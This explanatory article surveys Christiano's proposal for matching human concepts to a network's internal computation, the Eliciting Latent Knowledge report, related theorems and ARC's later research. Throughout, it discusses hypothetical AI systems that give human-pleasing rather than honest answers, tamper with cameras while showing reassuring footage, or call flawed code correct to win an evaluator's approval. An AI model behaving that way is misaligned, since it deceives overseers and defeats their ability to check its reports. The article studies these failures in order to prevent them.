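# Can human concepts be matched to the internal computation of a neural network?

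## The proposal and what it would take to work

Matching human concepts to the internal computation of a neural network is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Developers choose an AI system's training data and objective, but they do not write the steps that turn an input into an output. Those steps emerge from training as arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which has no labels such as "cat" or "room". If people could find the part of the computation that corresponds to "there is a cat in the room", they could use it to check whether there is a cat, instead of relying on what the system outputs when asked.

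In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed treating this as a problem of matching two models of the world, the AI's and a person's. He then asked whether anyone could plausibly learn such a correspondence.

### Networks, activations and the tools for examining them

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, applies a simple fixed function to each sum (a common one replaces negative values with zero) and passes the results on. In a network for images, the first layer takes the brightness of each pixel. The weights start out random. During training, gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones.

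Activations are the numbers that a network's inner layers compute for a given input. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Each layer produces a list of activations, and each position in that list is called a neuron. The concept of a cat would be easiest to match if one neuron had a high activation whenever a cat was present and a low one otherwise.

A concept need not correspond to a single neuron, so researchers often look for a direction, a fixed weighted sum of activations that they propose as the place where the network stores the concept. If a layer has activations a₁ to aₙ, a direction with weights w₁ to wₙ gives the score w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ. Under this proposal, the score is high when the concept applies. The weighted sum is called a direction because the n activations define a point in n-dimensional space, and the score measures how far that point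 lies along one line through the space.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a human label from activations. To build one for cats, a team might run the network on several thousand videos, record the activations at one layer, have people mark each video "cat" or "no cat", and fit a direction and a threshold that separate the two groups. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, because activations can also contain information that doesn't affect the output.

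Researchers test whether the network uses a concept by changing its activations while it runs and checking whether the output changes as the concept implies. Suppose a network predicts the next few seconds of a video, and a probe has found a candidate direction for "cat in the room" in its activations. Increasing the activation along that direction during footage of a room without a cat should make the network predict frames with a cat in them, while leaving the furniture where it was. If the predicted frames stay the same, the network doesn't use the direction to make its prediction, even though the direction correlates with cats.

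Such a network may well contain something worth finding. In a talk summary that Adrian Gerlach posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano's example is a video model that infers objects' positions and velocities, without being asked to, because doing so helps it predict the next frame. The positions and velocities are part of the network's world model, which is whatever a person or an AI uses internally to represent the state of the world and predict observations.

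### Two models of one world

Christiano's formal version gives the person a world model with four parts:

- S, the set of possible histories of the world, each of which might specify some rigid objects and how they move over time;
- P, a probability distribution over S, which covers both how things probably start out and how they tend to change;
- Ω, the set of possible observations, such as videos;
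- O, a function that takes each history to the observation it would produce.

The AI has a world model of the same form, with parts S′, P′, Ω and O′. The two models share only Ω. The AI's histories may contain no rigid objects, only small parts that move continuously and sometimes stick together. It may classify plants without a category for trees.

Ordinary language gets its meaning from the person's model. Christiano represents this with a function, Answer, which takes a question q and a probability distribution over S and returns a reply. An AI whose inferences run over S′ therefore needs a way across to S, and the route he wanted is a map c from S′ to S. Given an observation ω, the AI works out which of its own states would explain it, translates them with c, and only then applies Answer:

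IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

A rival rule leaves c out. It takes the observation and infers what an ideally careful person would believe on seeing it:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The rival rule also defines a map between the two models. This observation-based map is written c\* to distinguish it from the intended correspondence c. Given an AI state s′, it computes the observation that s′ predicts, then finds the human states that would best explain that observation: c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

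Christiano chose a simple case, in which people reason by exact probabilistic inference over a tidy set of histories, because he expected the difficulty it exposes to persist in realistic cases. He did not believe that people actually reason this way.

Even the intended map discards whatever the person's model cannot represent. If the AI represents bacteria and the person does not, c drops the bacteria, and Alice's illness looks like bad luck. In a more worrying case, the AI builds tiny machines that control events while the translated description shows people in charge. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem. He later tentatively concluded that it is not fundamental, because events that people cannot understand do harm only through consequences that people can understand.

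### The hacked camera

Suppose an AI watches an empty room through a camera, and an intruder takes over the feed and plays footage of a cat. The AI's model represents this situation as a different state from a room with a real cat, perhaps because the model can explain faint regularities in the false footage that a person would take for noise.

The person's model also includes the possibility of a hacked camera, but gives it a very low probability. Suppose that, before looking, the person assigns a probability of one half to a cat in front of a working camera, and one in a million to an empty room with a feed hacked to show a cat. Both would produce the video now on the screen. After seeing it, the person should put the probability of hacking at 0.000001 / 0.500001, or about two in a million. The observation-based map reproduces this inference, so its answer is "cat". The intended map takes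 the AI's hacked-camera state to the person's hacked-camera state, so its answer is "no cat, false video".

| Situation | Video shows | Intended map | Observation-based map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in the room, honest camera | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Empty room, honest camera | Empty room | No cat | No cat |
| Empty room, hacked camera | Cat | No cat, false video | Cat |

The two maps give the same answers whenever the camera shows what actually happened. Those are also the cases that people can label reliably, so if a developer trains an AI only on questions whose answers are certain, both maps will score perfectly.

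*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a longer report, superseded Christiano's post in December 2021. It replaced the cat with a diamond in a vault guarded by an AI, and called a system that follows the intended map a "direct translator" and one that follows the observation-based map a "human simulator". When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report also pointed out that labeling mistakes make the problem worse, because if the people who label the training videos are ever fooled, the human simulator copies their error and scores better than the direct translator.

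A later paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), makes the ambiguity precise with a theorem. It defines an honest answer as the one that the AI's own model makes most probable, and considers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in situations outside it. If the training method does not favour any of the systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. The theorem attaches no probability to this outcome, so it rules out a guarantee of honesty but leaves open how often training would produce such a system. It also assumes that the AI and the people share the same variables, which makes translation trivial. The trouble with the hacked camera would therefore arise even if the AI's concepts matched ours exactly, and a mismatch of concepts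 would be an additional problem. The theorem does not cover methods that choose between systems by something other than their behaviour, such as their internal computation.

### Why the wrong map may be easier to learn

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, one might hope that training produces the simplest, and that the simplest is the honest one. Researchers call a built-in preference for simpler solutions a simplicity prior. A convenient measure of simplicity is the number of bits needed to write a solution down.

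Christiano worried that the observation-based rule might take fewer bits to specify than the intended one. Both rules need the AI's world model. The intended rule also needs the translation c, which might be very complicated because it has to spell out what a cat is in terms of whatever the AI uses in place of cats. The observation-based rule needs the person's model, P and O, but no translation. The person's model may take few bits to write down, since people form their picture of the world roughly by looking for simple accounts that predict ordinary experience well. It takes fewer still because both models describe the same world. As Christiano and colleagues later noted, the person's model also stays the same length as the AI's model grows, while the translation can keep getting longer.

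He called this argument shaky. The AI's world model and c together already imply most of a human world model, so the bits used to specify c might be offset by the bits saved in specifying the person's model. He said that nobody could settle the comparison without working through concrete models.

A related problem he had described shortly before supports the same conclusion. An AI that predicts the world well must also predict people, so it already contains most of what it needs to imitate their answers. For illustration, he supposed a world model of a trillion bits. An honest translation into natural language would add 10,000 bits, while a pointer to "what a person would say here" would add only 1,000. A simplicity prior would then favor imitation.

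### Lining up the models

Christiano responded by proposing to compare the two models directly and find which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. A good match would have to meet many conditions, such as that a small change in the AI's state translates into a small change in the person's. Simplicity would no longer be the main test, and would be at most one of these conditions. He expected a single method to solve both of his problems, because an AI that answers from a matched part of its own computation would not need to copy a human labeller. He still used the copying problem as a check on the method. Speed of computation and locality seemed to him natural criteria for matching two models, but using them naively could make copying more likely.

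Christiano thought the nearest existing practice was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers look at neurons and try to work out what they compute, or start from a concept and look for neurons that compute it. They do not usually accept an interpretation just because it is the shortest one that fits. He thought his own work might turn out to have been an attempt at a theory of what interpretability should do, including in cases where the correspondence between concepts and computation is complex and the aim is a much fuller understanding. He wavered on how strong the analogy was.

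The December report argued that if one neuron represented whether the diamond was in the room, people could look at that neuron. They would still have to rule out that it represented whether a *person would think* the diamond was there, perhaps by examining its relations to other neurons. The problem is harder when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals. A method with enough freedom can then produce the structure researchers hope to find even if the network doesn't contain it, so they need some principle for telling a false match from a real one. Christiano and colleagues wanted a principle that would work however the AI computed, whereas most interpretability research studies existing networks and tries to keep up as they improve.

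Christiano wrote that his immediate aim was to find out "whether learning this correspondence is actually plausible". If he succeeded, he would step back and see how this changed his overall view of alignment, which he thought might shift a lot. If he failed, he hoped to learn at least a bit more about why the two world models are hard to match. By December he was giving odds for the wider problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, of which matching world models is one part. He put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

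### Four questions

Whether the proposal can work depends on four things, which different kinds of evidence bear on: existence, uniqueness, learnability and reliability.

The existence problem is whether there is a good map at all. Christiano assumed that there is, on the intuition that two reasonable models of the same world should translate into each other. The assumption would fail if some state in the AI's model covered both rooms with cats and rooms without, because a map gives only one output for each input and so could not tell them apart. Evidence for the assumption would be a feature of the network's computation that tracks the real cat, even when the video is false, and that the network uses to make its predictions. Christiano and colleagues include almost the same criterion among their signs that an AI "knows" something. They look for a feature that correlates robustly with the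 fact in question, where the correlation is what lowers the loss. A probe can test whether a feature correlates with the cat's presence, but testing whether the network uses the feature requires an intervention. The map need not cover borderline cases, because the December report requires answers only to plain questions with unambiguous answers.

If a good map exists, it may not be unique. Both maps in the table fit the honest videos perfectly. It is an open question whether further conditions on the internal match would exclude the observation-based map and every other incorrect one. A theorem could show that any two maps meeting the conditions differ only in trivial ways, such as the names they give to states. The conditions would be too weak if two maps met all of them but still disagreed about the hacked camera. The same problem arises for causal abstraction, the claim that a network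 carries out some simpler algorithm, because a flexible enough map can produce a meaningless match.

Learnability means that the map can be found in practice. Even if a map exists and is the only one that fits, finding it could take more data or computing time than anyone has. Christiano and colleagues require that the whole procedure use only a little more computation than training the AI without it, since developers under competitive pressure might otherwise skip it. The labels can come only from situations that people understand. A convincing positive result would be a procedure that starts from such labels and recovers the intended map in a network whose hidden facts the experimenters know but did not give to the procedure.

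The map is reliable if it gives correct answers in situations that weren't used to find it. A score of 99 per cent on new, genuine videos doesn't show that a probe has found the intended map, because the observation-based map would also score well on them. To tell the two apart, a team would have to fit the probe on genuine footage alone and then run it on forged footage of a cat that isn't there. The intended map would still give the answer "no cat", while the observation-based map would give "cat" whenever the forgery was good. The team can score that test only if it has some other way of knowing what was in the room, because people who see only the video would also answer "cat".

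## Thought experiments on picking out the right map

The intended map and the observation-based map give the same answers on honest footage, so developers need another condition to choose between them. In 2021, Christiano and a few collaborators tested candidate conditions with thought experiments. They would propose a condition that the intended map should satisfy and the observation-based map should not, then try to imagine an AI for which the condition still favored the observation-based map.

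### The vault and the worst-case standard

Christiano and colleagues set most of their examples in the diamond vault, where the AI keeps thieves out by operating the building's machinery. Its core is a predictor, a network that takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while producing footage that looks just as good.

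The developers therefore attach a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They want training to produce a reporter that uses the intended map. To make the problem concrete, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing how they depend on each other. The person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The intended map is then a short procedure that checks the points until it finds the diamond and gives the person's name for that place.

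They then played a game in which a builder proposes a way of training the reporter and a breaker describes an AI for which that training would produce a bad reporter. The builder may reply that the case is incoherent or that training would still find the intended map, but not that the case is improbable. To win, the breaker has to show that the reporter's answer is plainly wrong and that the AI "knows" better. For example, the predictor might forecast the footage correctly only because its computation includes the fake diamond, while the reporter's answer is that the real diamond is in place.

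One coherent counterexample is enough to defeat a proposal. Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because they feared that a method that works for AI systems of roughly human ability might soon fail on more capable ones, with little warning and no time to replace it. The standard also speeds up research, since a team can go through many proposals on paper in the time it would take to test one by experiment.

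A counterexample under this standard shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that any real network has the structure the breaker imagined, or how often training would go wrong. Christiano and colleagues accepted that no real network will do all its reasoning in one tidy Bayes net. They argued that real networks probably do something similar in places, and that it would be odd for a method to succeed on a messy network and fail on a tidy one. This argument is reasonable, but weaker when a condition fails only for a predictor of extreme size or shape, as several conditions below do.

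### Better labels

The first proposal was to separate the two maps with better training data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gives a wrong answer in training, but a reporter that simulates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred flaws, answers correctly. This second reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no person knows.

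AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but gradient descent may find a good predictive model with much less computation than it takes to explain one. For example, training a stronger version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could well take less computation than training a system that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. With about as much computation as the assistants, the vault's AI could then exploit facts that the assistants hadn't yet taught anyone.

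As a last resort, people could adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, regardless of how they found it. In the worst case, that model has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people could use it to predict videos but not to label them. Christiano and colleagues concluded that data alone would not be enough, and that a method must also favor some reporters over others based on how they compute their answers.

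### A world with known rules

Earlier that year Mark Xu, who co-wrote the vault report, had worked with Christiano on an example simple enough to program. It uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

In Xu's *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* (2021), a person watches a region of 10¹⁰ by 10¹⁰ cells through a camera. The camera divides the region into 1000 by 1000 squares and, every 10⁸ steps, produces a frame showing only the number of live cells in each square. Each square covers 10⁷ by 10⁷ cells, so its count can range from zero to 10¹⁴. A complete description of the region takes up to 10²⁰ bits, while a frame holds at most about 47 million.

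The person's world model contains only three kinds of thing:

- still life, which stays as it is;
- soup, which churns unpredictably and may grow, shrink, vanish, settle into still life or throw off gliders;
- gliders, five-cell patterns that move diagonally by one cell every four steps, or two and a half camera squares per frame.

Soup also turns any still life it touches into more soup. The AI's world model is the board itself and its exact rules. The intended map uses the cells to classify each part of the board as still life, soup or gliders.

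Suppose someone designs a soup that regulates itself to keep the count in each square constant. It looks identical to still life on camera, so the observation-based map classifies it as still life. Xu added a story in which this error matters. A glider carries the result of a measurement across the board, and people have built thick walls of still life to keep soup away from it. Self-regulating soup could replace part of a wall and deflect the glider while every frame showed the wall intact, much as the hacked camera showed a cat.

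### Agreement under change

A good map should respect the way each model changes over time. Starting from a state s′ of the board, one can translate it with a map C and then step forward using the person's rules, P. Or one can step forward using the AI's rules, P′, and then translate. The two routes should lead to the same place:

P(C(s′)) = C(P′(s′))

Xu pointed out that a useless map satisfies this equation. If C sends every state of the board to the empty grid, the left-hand side is empty because the person's rules leave an empty grid empty, and the right-hand side is empty because C returns the empty grid whatever P′ has done. The two sides always match, but under this map the answer to every question about soup is that there is none.

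A more elaborate map may also pass. Gliders and still lifes behave so predictably that the person's model might be able to contain a computer built from them. C could write the state of the whole board into that computer's memory, along with a program that works out the board's next state. Running the computer for one step in the person's model would give the same result as advancing the real board and translating again. This map would keep all the information about the board, but it would translate a patch of soup into a pattern in an imaginary computer.

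A training score that penalized uncertainty would push the map in this direction, because the person's rules are precise about gliders and vague about soup. Sometimes those rules are wrong. The person has no concept of a glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders indefinitely, and mistakes it for soup. When the AI predicts that one gun will emit a billion gliders, the intended map produces a description that has almost no chance of being true under the person's model.

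One could also require the translated state to reproduce the counts on camera. That excludes the empty grid, but not the observation-based map, which selects human states by how well they fit the counts. On self-regulating soup, the observation-based map even satisfies the equation better than the intended map does. It translates the soup into still life, which does not change under the person's rules, and the counts do stay the same. The intended map translates it into soup, which would grow or shrink under those rules.

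Christiano had tried a broader version of the condition in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (2021). He started from states close to the perfect forgery, such as one in which the false footage has a visible glitch. The observation-based map sends the perfect forgery to "cat" and the glitchy one to "hacked camera", so a tiny change in the AI's state causes a large change in the person's. The intended map doesn't do this. To use this difference, he considered changes that people can describe in words, such as turning the camera slightly left. If f′ makes change t to the AI's state s′ and f makes it to the person's state, then the map c should roughly satisfy c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

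Christiano couldn't find a way to make this work, because developers don't have f′. They would have to solve another translation problem to learn which change in the AI's state corresponds to turning the camera, and the obvious shortcut is the observation-based map. They could instead assume that changing a few bits of the AI's state is always a small change, but he thought such assumptions were very brittle.

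### Simplicity and computing time

Christiano argued that the observation-based map might take fewer bits to write down, but his argument was shaky, partly because nobody had worked through an example. An appendix to the vault report gives one. It uses a second version of the Game of Life in which people recognize several kinds of object by their size and behavior. The intended map has to contain the exact cell pattern of each kind, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The observation-based map contains the rules for how the objects behave, and its length grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, a penalty on complexity could therefore favor the observation-based map.

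Training a separate reporter for each narrow question helps, because the intended map then needs only a few concepts while the competing map still needs most of the human model. A large enough predictor can cancel this advantage. For example, if the predictor works in terms of physical fields, a reporter that counts the people in a room has to build up from fields to atoms, molecules and then bodies. Christiano and colleagues conceded that this example is not very realistic and that the physical world has a limited number of layers.

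Evan Hubinger worked with Christiano on the danger that an AI will reuse its model of people to imitate their answers. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), he was less pessimistic about how much complexity honesty adds. He thought it quite plausible that an AI which models people already contains most of the information about language that honest answers require, so that honesty would add few extra bits. But the information might be hard to extract if the AI modeled people neuron by neuron, and it might be mixed with human mistakes.

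Hubinger also examined variants of a repair that Christiano had proposed. One variant gives the honest answerer a discount in bits if its answers match a modeled person's on every question the person understands. If the modeled person understands nothing, the answers match automatically, just as the empty grid automatically passes the test of agreement under change. The discount then disappears, and Hubinger considered this problem nearly fatal to that variant.

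A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The observation-based map has to reconstruct a person's whole view of the scene from the video to answer even one question, whereas the intended map can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The breaker replies that if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, searching through them could take longer than simulating the person, which takes the same time however large the predictor becomes.

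That reply assumes that the person's inference is easy, which is not true in general. For example, nobody can feasibly infer the text of a well-encrypted message without the key. But an encrypted message doesn't help to separate the maps, because the predictor can't read it either. The developers would need training questions that are very hard to answer from the video but easy to answer from the predictor's activations. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone might construct such a set, and they considered this the most hopeful case they had examined by then.

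### What the reporter reads

The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes, so a reporter that depends on it is suspicious. The intended map can read earlier activations, which represent the diamond itself. Developers could attach reporters at different depths and penalize each one for all the computation needed before it can answer. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. The intended map can output "stolen" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while the observation-based map can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the rip will show on camera.

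The breaker reverses the order of events. A careful robber, who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out, first rigs the camera to always show it. At that point, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undecided. To save computation, a reporter could stop as soon as it has computed either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. Here it stops once the camera is rigged and answers "safe".

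Another condition is that the map should work only with its own predictor, just as a translation method is specific to one language. The intended map might detect the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. This check would give meaningless answers with any other predictor. The observation-based map needs only the video, so it works with every predictor that represents video in the same way. Developers could therefore give a reporter a larger penalty the more predictors it works with.

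A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by memorizing a description of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever it is attached to a different one. Memorizing the description takes extra bits, so the intended map might still need fewer bits overall. But it takes few extra bits if the predictor is large and also simple to describe. This combination is possible in the Game of Life, where three short rules govern all 10²⁰ cells.

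Developers could also compare answers across inputs. Suppose two action sequences are almost identical, but the tampering is visible in only one of the resulting videos. If the reporter's answer is "tampering" only for that video, it is probably using the observation-based map. To pass this check, a bad reporter would have to give consistent answers across many inputs, since people could compare any of them, and this might take more computation than honest translation.

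Christiano and colleagues had only a general argument against this condition, which they called "very far from watertight". They suspected that some false but consistent set of answers always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would establish the truth. They also expected that in some possible worlds a reporter could find such answers with little computation, since the checks depend mostly on the human model and not on the size of the predictor.

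### Could there be two good matches?

Although each separate condition had failed, Christiano had a more general reason to expect a single answer. In 2021 he conjectured that a given model can't normally have two equally good correspondences with a person's model, because a second one would require an extraordinary coincidence. People can easily see several faces in one cloud because a face needs only a few blobs in roughly the right places. A correspondence that finds people and dogs in an AI's model has to reproduce much more, including how the dogs run around and how the people talk about what the dogs are doing. Each such causal link rules out candidate correspondences. Even people's ability to judge whether a dog is present ties their statements closely to the dog.

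He allowed some exceptions. A large world may contain the same scene in several places, or the model may not determine which of two identical twins is which. This would leave a short list of options, and he would be happy for developers to see all of them. Correspondences may also differ slightly in where they draw the edge of an object or the boundary of a category, but these differences don't matter.

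Christiano and colleagues expressed a similar intuition through a story in which the aliens who simulate our universe give us the code. Science might have taken tens of thousands of years to discover that code, but once people had it, they might need only a few years to find themselves in it. The right correspondence would then seem obvious. This did not satisfy Christiano and colleagues, who wanted to describe how people would recognize the right correspondence in any model they might receive.

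The conjecture depends on what counts as a good correspondence, and Christiano had no definition of one. He dismissed maps that in effect recompute everything from scratch, which would presumably exclude the computer made of gliders. An exclusion like this is essential because a later theorem shows that a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm.

Christiano's most concrete attempt at a criterion used a causal chain. In the AI's model, A causes B, B causes C, and the video depends on all three. The person has a coarser version of each variable and believes the coarse versions of A and B are related in a certain way. Under the intended map, examining the link from A to B is enough to confirm this relation, and it still holds if the rest of the model is replaced with noise. Under the observation-based map, the person infers both variables from the video, so the relation holds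 only while the whole model is producing the usual kind of video. He thought it was a bad sign if a simple relation held for such a roundabout reason.

To turn this into a test, he considered whether coarse A and coarse C are independent once coarse B is known, as a chain would suggest. The intended map can also fail this test, because coarse B leaves out details of B through which A still affects C. And if the video reveals the sum of A and C, then learning A also gives C. The conjecture is plausible for a rich model, but these attempts do not give developers a rule they could apply.

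### A theorem about feedback on behavior

To prove that accurate feedback on behavior cannot by itself guarantee honesty, Friedl and colleagues represent training as a causal influence diagram. Its nodes stand for chance events, the AI's decisions and the score it receives, and its arrows show what influences what. In one example, an AI judges whether pieces of code are correct. Correctness is a chance node, the AI's answer is a decision node, and an engineer's verdict determines the score. If the engineer can't observe correctness directly, they can only reward the answer that seems most likely.

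They define an agent as a rule for how to behave under every possible change in circumstances. They call it robustly capable if it earns the best achievable score under each change. For instance, an AI that answers questions about the weather should stop relying on a wind gauge once it learns the gauge has jammed at zero.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that if an AI is sufficiently capable and has enough information, its honest answers (those that report its own best guess) are exactly the correct ones. Rewarding correct answers is therefore a tempting way to train honesty.

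The impossibility proof then compares the goal of giving the correct answer with the goal of giving the answer that the engineer would approve. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, the same behavior is optimal for both goals in every training situation, so an agent that pursues approval gets a perfect score. If the training method does not favor some agents with perfect scores over others, it may produce this one. When the agent later receives code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, it answers "correct", although the honest answer is "incorrect". If the engineer instead makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the AI can learn, every robustly capable agent will reproduce the engineer's answers.

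This proof depends mainly on the assumption that the method does not favor any solution over others with the same score. Gradient descent does favor some of them, and the penalties on complexity and computing time were attempts to make use of such biases. The theorem shows that a bias toward one of these solutions has to come from something other than the score.

Two agents may behave identically throughout training even though one computes whether the code works and the other computes what the engineer will conclude. Feedback on their answers can't distinguish them, but feedback on their activations might. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as future work. However, a method that reads a network's internals isn't sound just because the theorem doesn't apply to it. Most of the failed conditions in the vault example also depended on how the reporter computes its answers.

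### From reporters to explanations

The Alignment Research Center's next approach was to look at the reasons behind an observation. *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) describes scientists who study a Game of Life world through two sensors. A pattern across both sensors appears surprisingly often, and they attribute it to an object they call a glider, without knowing that it consists of five live cells. They then train a network to generate realistic sensor readings, and it reproduces the pattern at the same rate. Some structure in the network should therefore correspond to gliders. The paper proposes explaining why the network produces the pattern so often, then counting a glider as present when that explanation, rather than coincidence, accounts for the readings.

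In the vault example, this would mean checking whether the diamond appears on screen for the usual reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this idea mechanistic anomaly detection. It would require an explanation of the network's normal behavior, but not a complete dictionary between the two models. For a time, ARC described its work as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

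In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes it as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Sampling runs the network on many random inputs and assumes that it would behave similarly on the rest. A "mechanistic" estimate starts from the weights and avoids that assumption, which matters if a network behaves well on every tested input but badly on a rare one. ARC conjectures that for any network design, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights.

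*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal view of the Alignment Research Center's program, reports an algorithm that does better than sampling for a basic type of network. The algorithm calculates statistics of the activations layer by layer, starting from the known distribution of the inputs. The result holds for networks with random weights. A trained network contains structure that the estimator would need to take into account, and ARC hopes to record that structure as training creates it. Starting from the final weights might be hopeless in the worst case, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis would reveal more than its inputs and outputs.

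This part of the plan is at an early stage. According to the same essay, ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part closest to the original question about the diamond, is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has yet stated it as a precise conjecture.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026) he describes the program as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than even odds. He still expects explanations to help developers define what they want in terms of the causes of what they observe, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently because it must first be able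 to find explanations. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the program is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

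## Theorems on whether two models of one world share concepts

Christiano's assumption that a good map exists rested on intuition. Researchers have since proved theorems that give exact conditions under which one model's concepts translate into another's. Some apply to any two agents that predict the same observations, and others apply only to networks that compute their outputs in a particular way. The theorems support Christiano's assumption only to the extent that their conditions hold for everyday concepts such as "cat" and for the networks people train.

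### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but does not observe directly, such as a coin's bias or the temperature of a gas. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with completely different latents. They ask when one agent's latent must be a function of the other's.

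Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to work out the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. You can determine it from any one region of the gas, and once you know it, observing the molecules in one region gives you almost no information about those in a distant one. An earlier version of the theory, in *Natural Latents: The Math*, required only that the latent be recoverable after dropping any one part. With two parts, this is the same as requiring recovery from any single part, since dropping one leaves the other. With more parts, recovery from any single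 part is a stronger requirement and gives smaller errors.

Suppose a person has the latent Λ and an AI has the latent Λ′. If Λ′ satisfies mediation and Λ satisfies redundancy, then Λ = g(Λ′) for some function g. By redundancy, the person can work out Λ from either part, so the two parts share all the information in Λ. By mediation, Λ′ accounts for everything the parts share, so it contains that information too.

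Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose the person's latent satisfies mediation and is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's latent, whichever mediating latent the AI uses. The AI could use X₁ or X₂ itself, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so the person's latent must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. This is the redundancy condition, so only natural latents have this guarantee. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

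### A coin flipped two thousand times

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1000. The AI's latent is the exact bias, and the person's latent is whether the first batch came up mostly heads. Once the bias is known, the two batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly.

Redundancy holds only approximately, because the second batch does not always have the same majority as the first. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The theorem's bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. The mediation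 error here is 0, so someone who knows the exact bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the majority.

Neither latent is natural by itself. The majority doesn't satisfy mediation, because a first batch with 900 heads predicts about 900 in the second, while "mostly heads" would also fit 600. The exact bias satisfies mediation but not redundancy. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), a blog post, calculates how far the exact bias falls short of redundancy in the similar case of a die. Adding the second run of rolls doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimate, which gives another half a bit of information about the exact bias, however long the two runs are.

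### When the conditions hold only approximately

Exact natural latents are rare. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), an earlier post in the same series, gives the example of a random bit and its copy. If the copy is perfect, the bit is a natural latent. If a fresh random bit replaces the copy one per cent of the time, the two variables still share 0.955 bits of information, but there is no longer any informative variable that both observers can compute with certainty.

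The same series considers two people who watch one room through cameras in opposite corners, with the room's contents as the intended latent. For normally distributed variables, it gives an exact trade-off between the two errors. Even when the views are almost identical, the best balance leaves an error of about a fifth of a bit in each condition. This error is small if the views share many bits, so ordinary noise weakens the theory only slightly.

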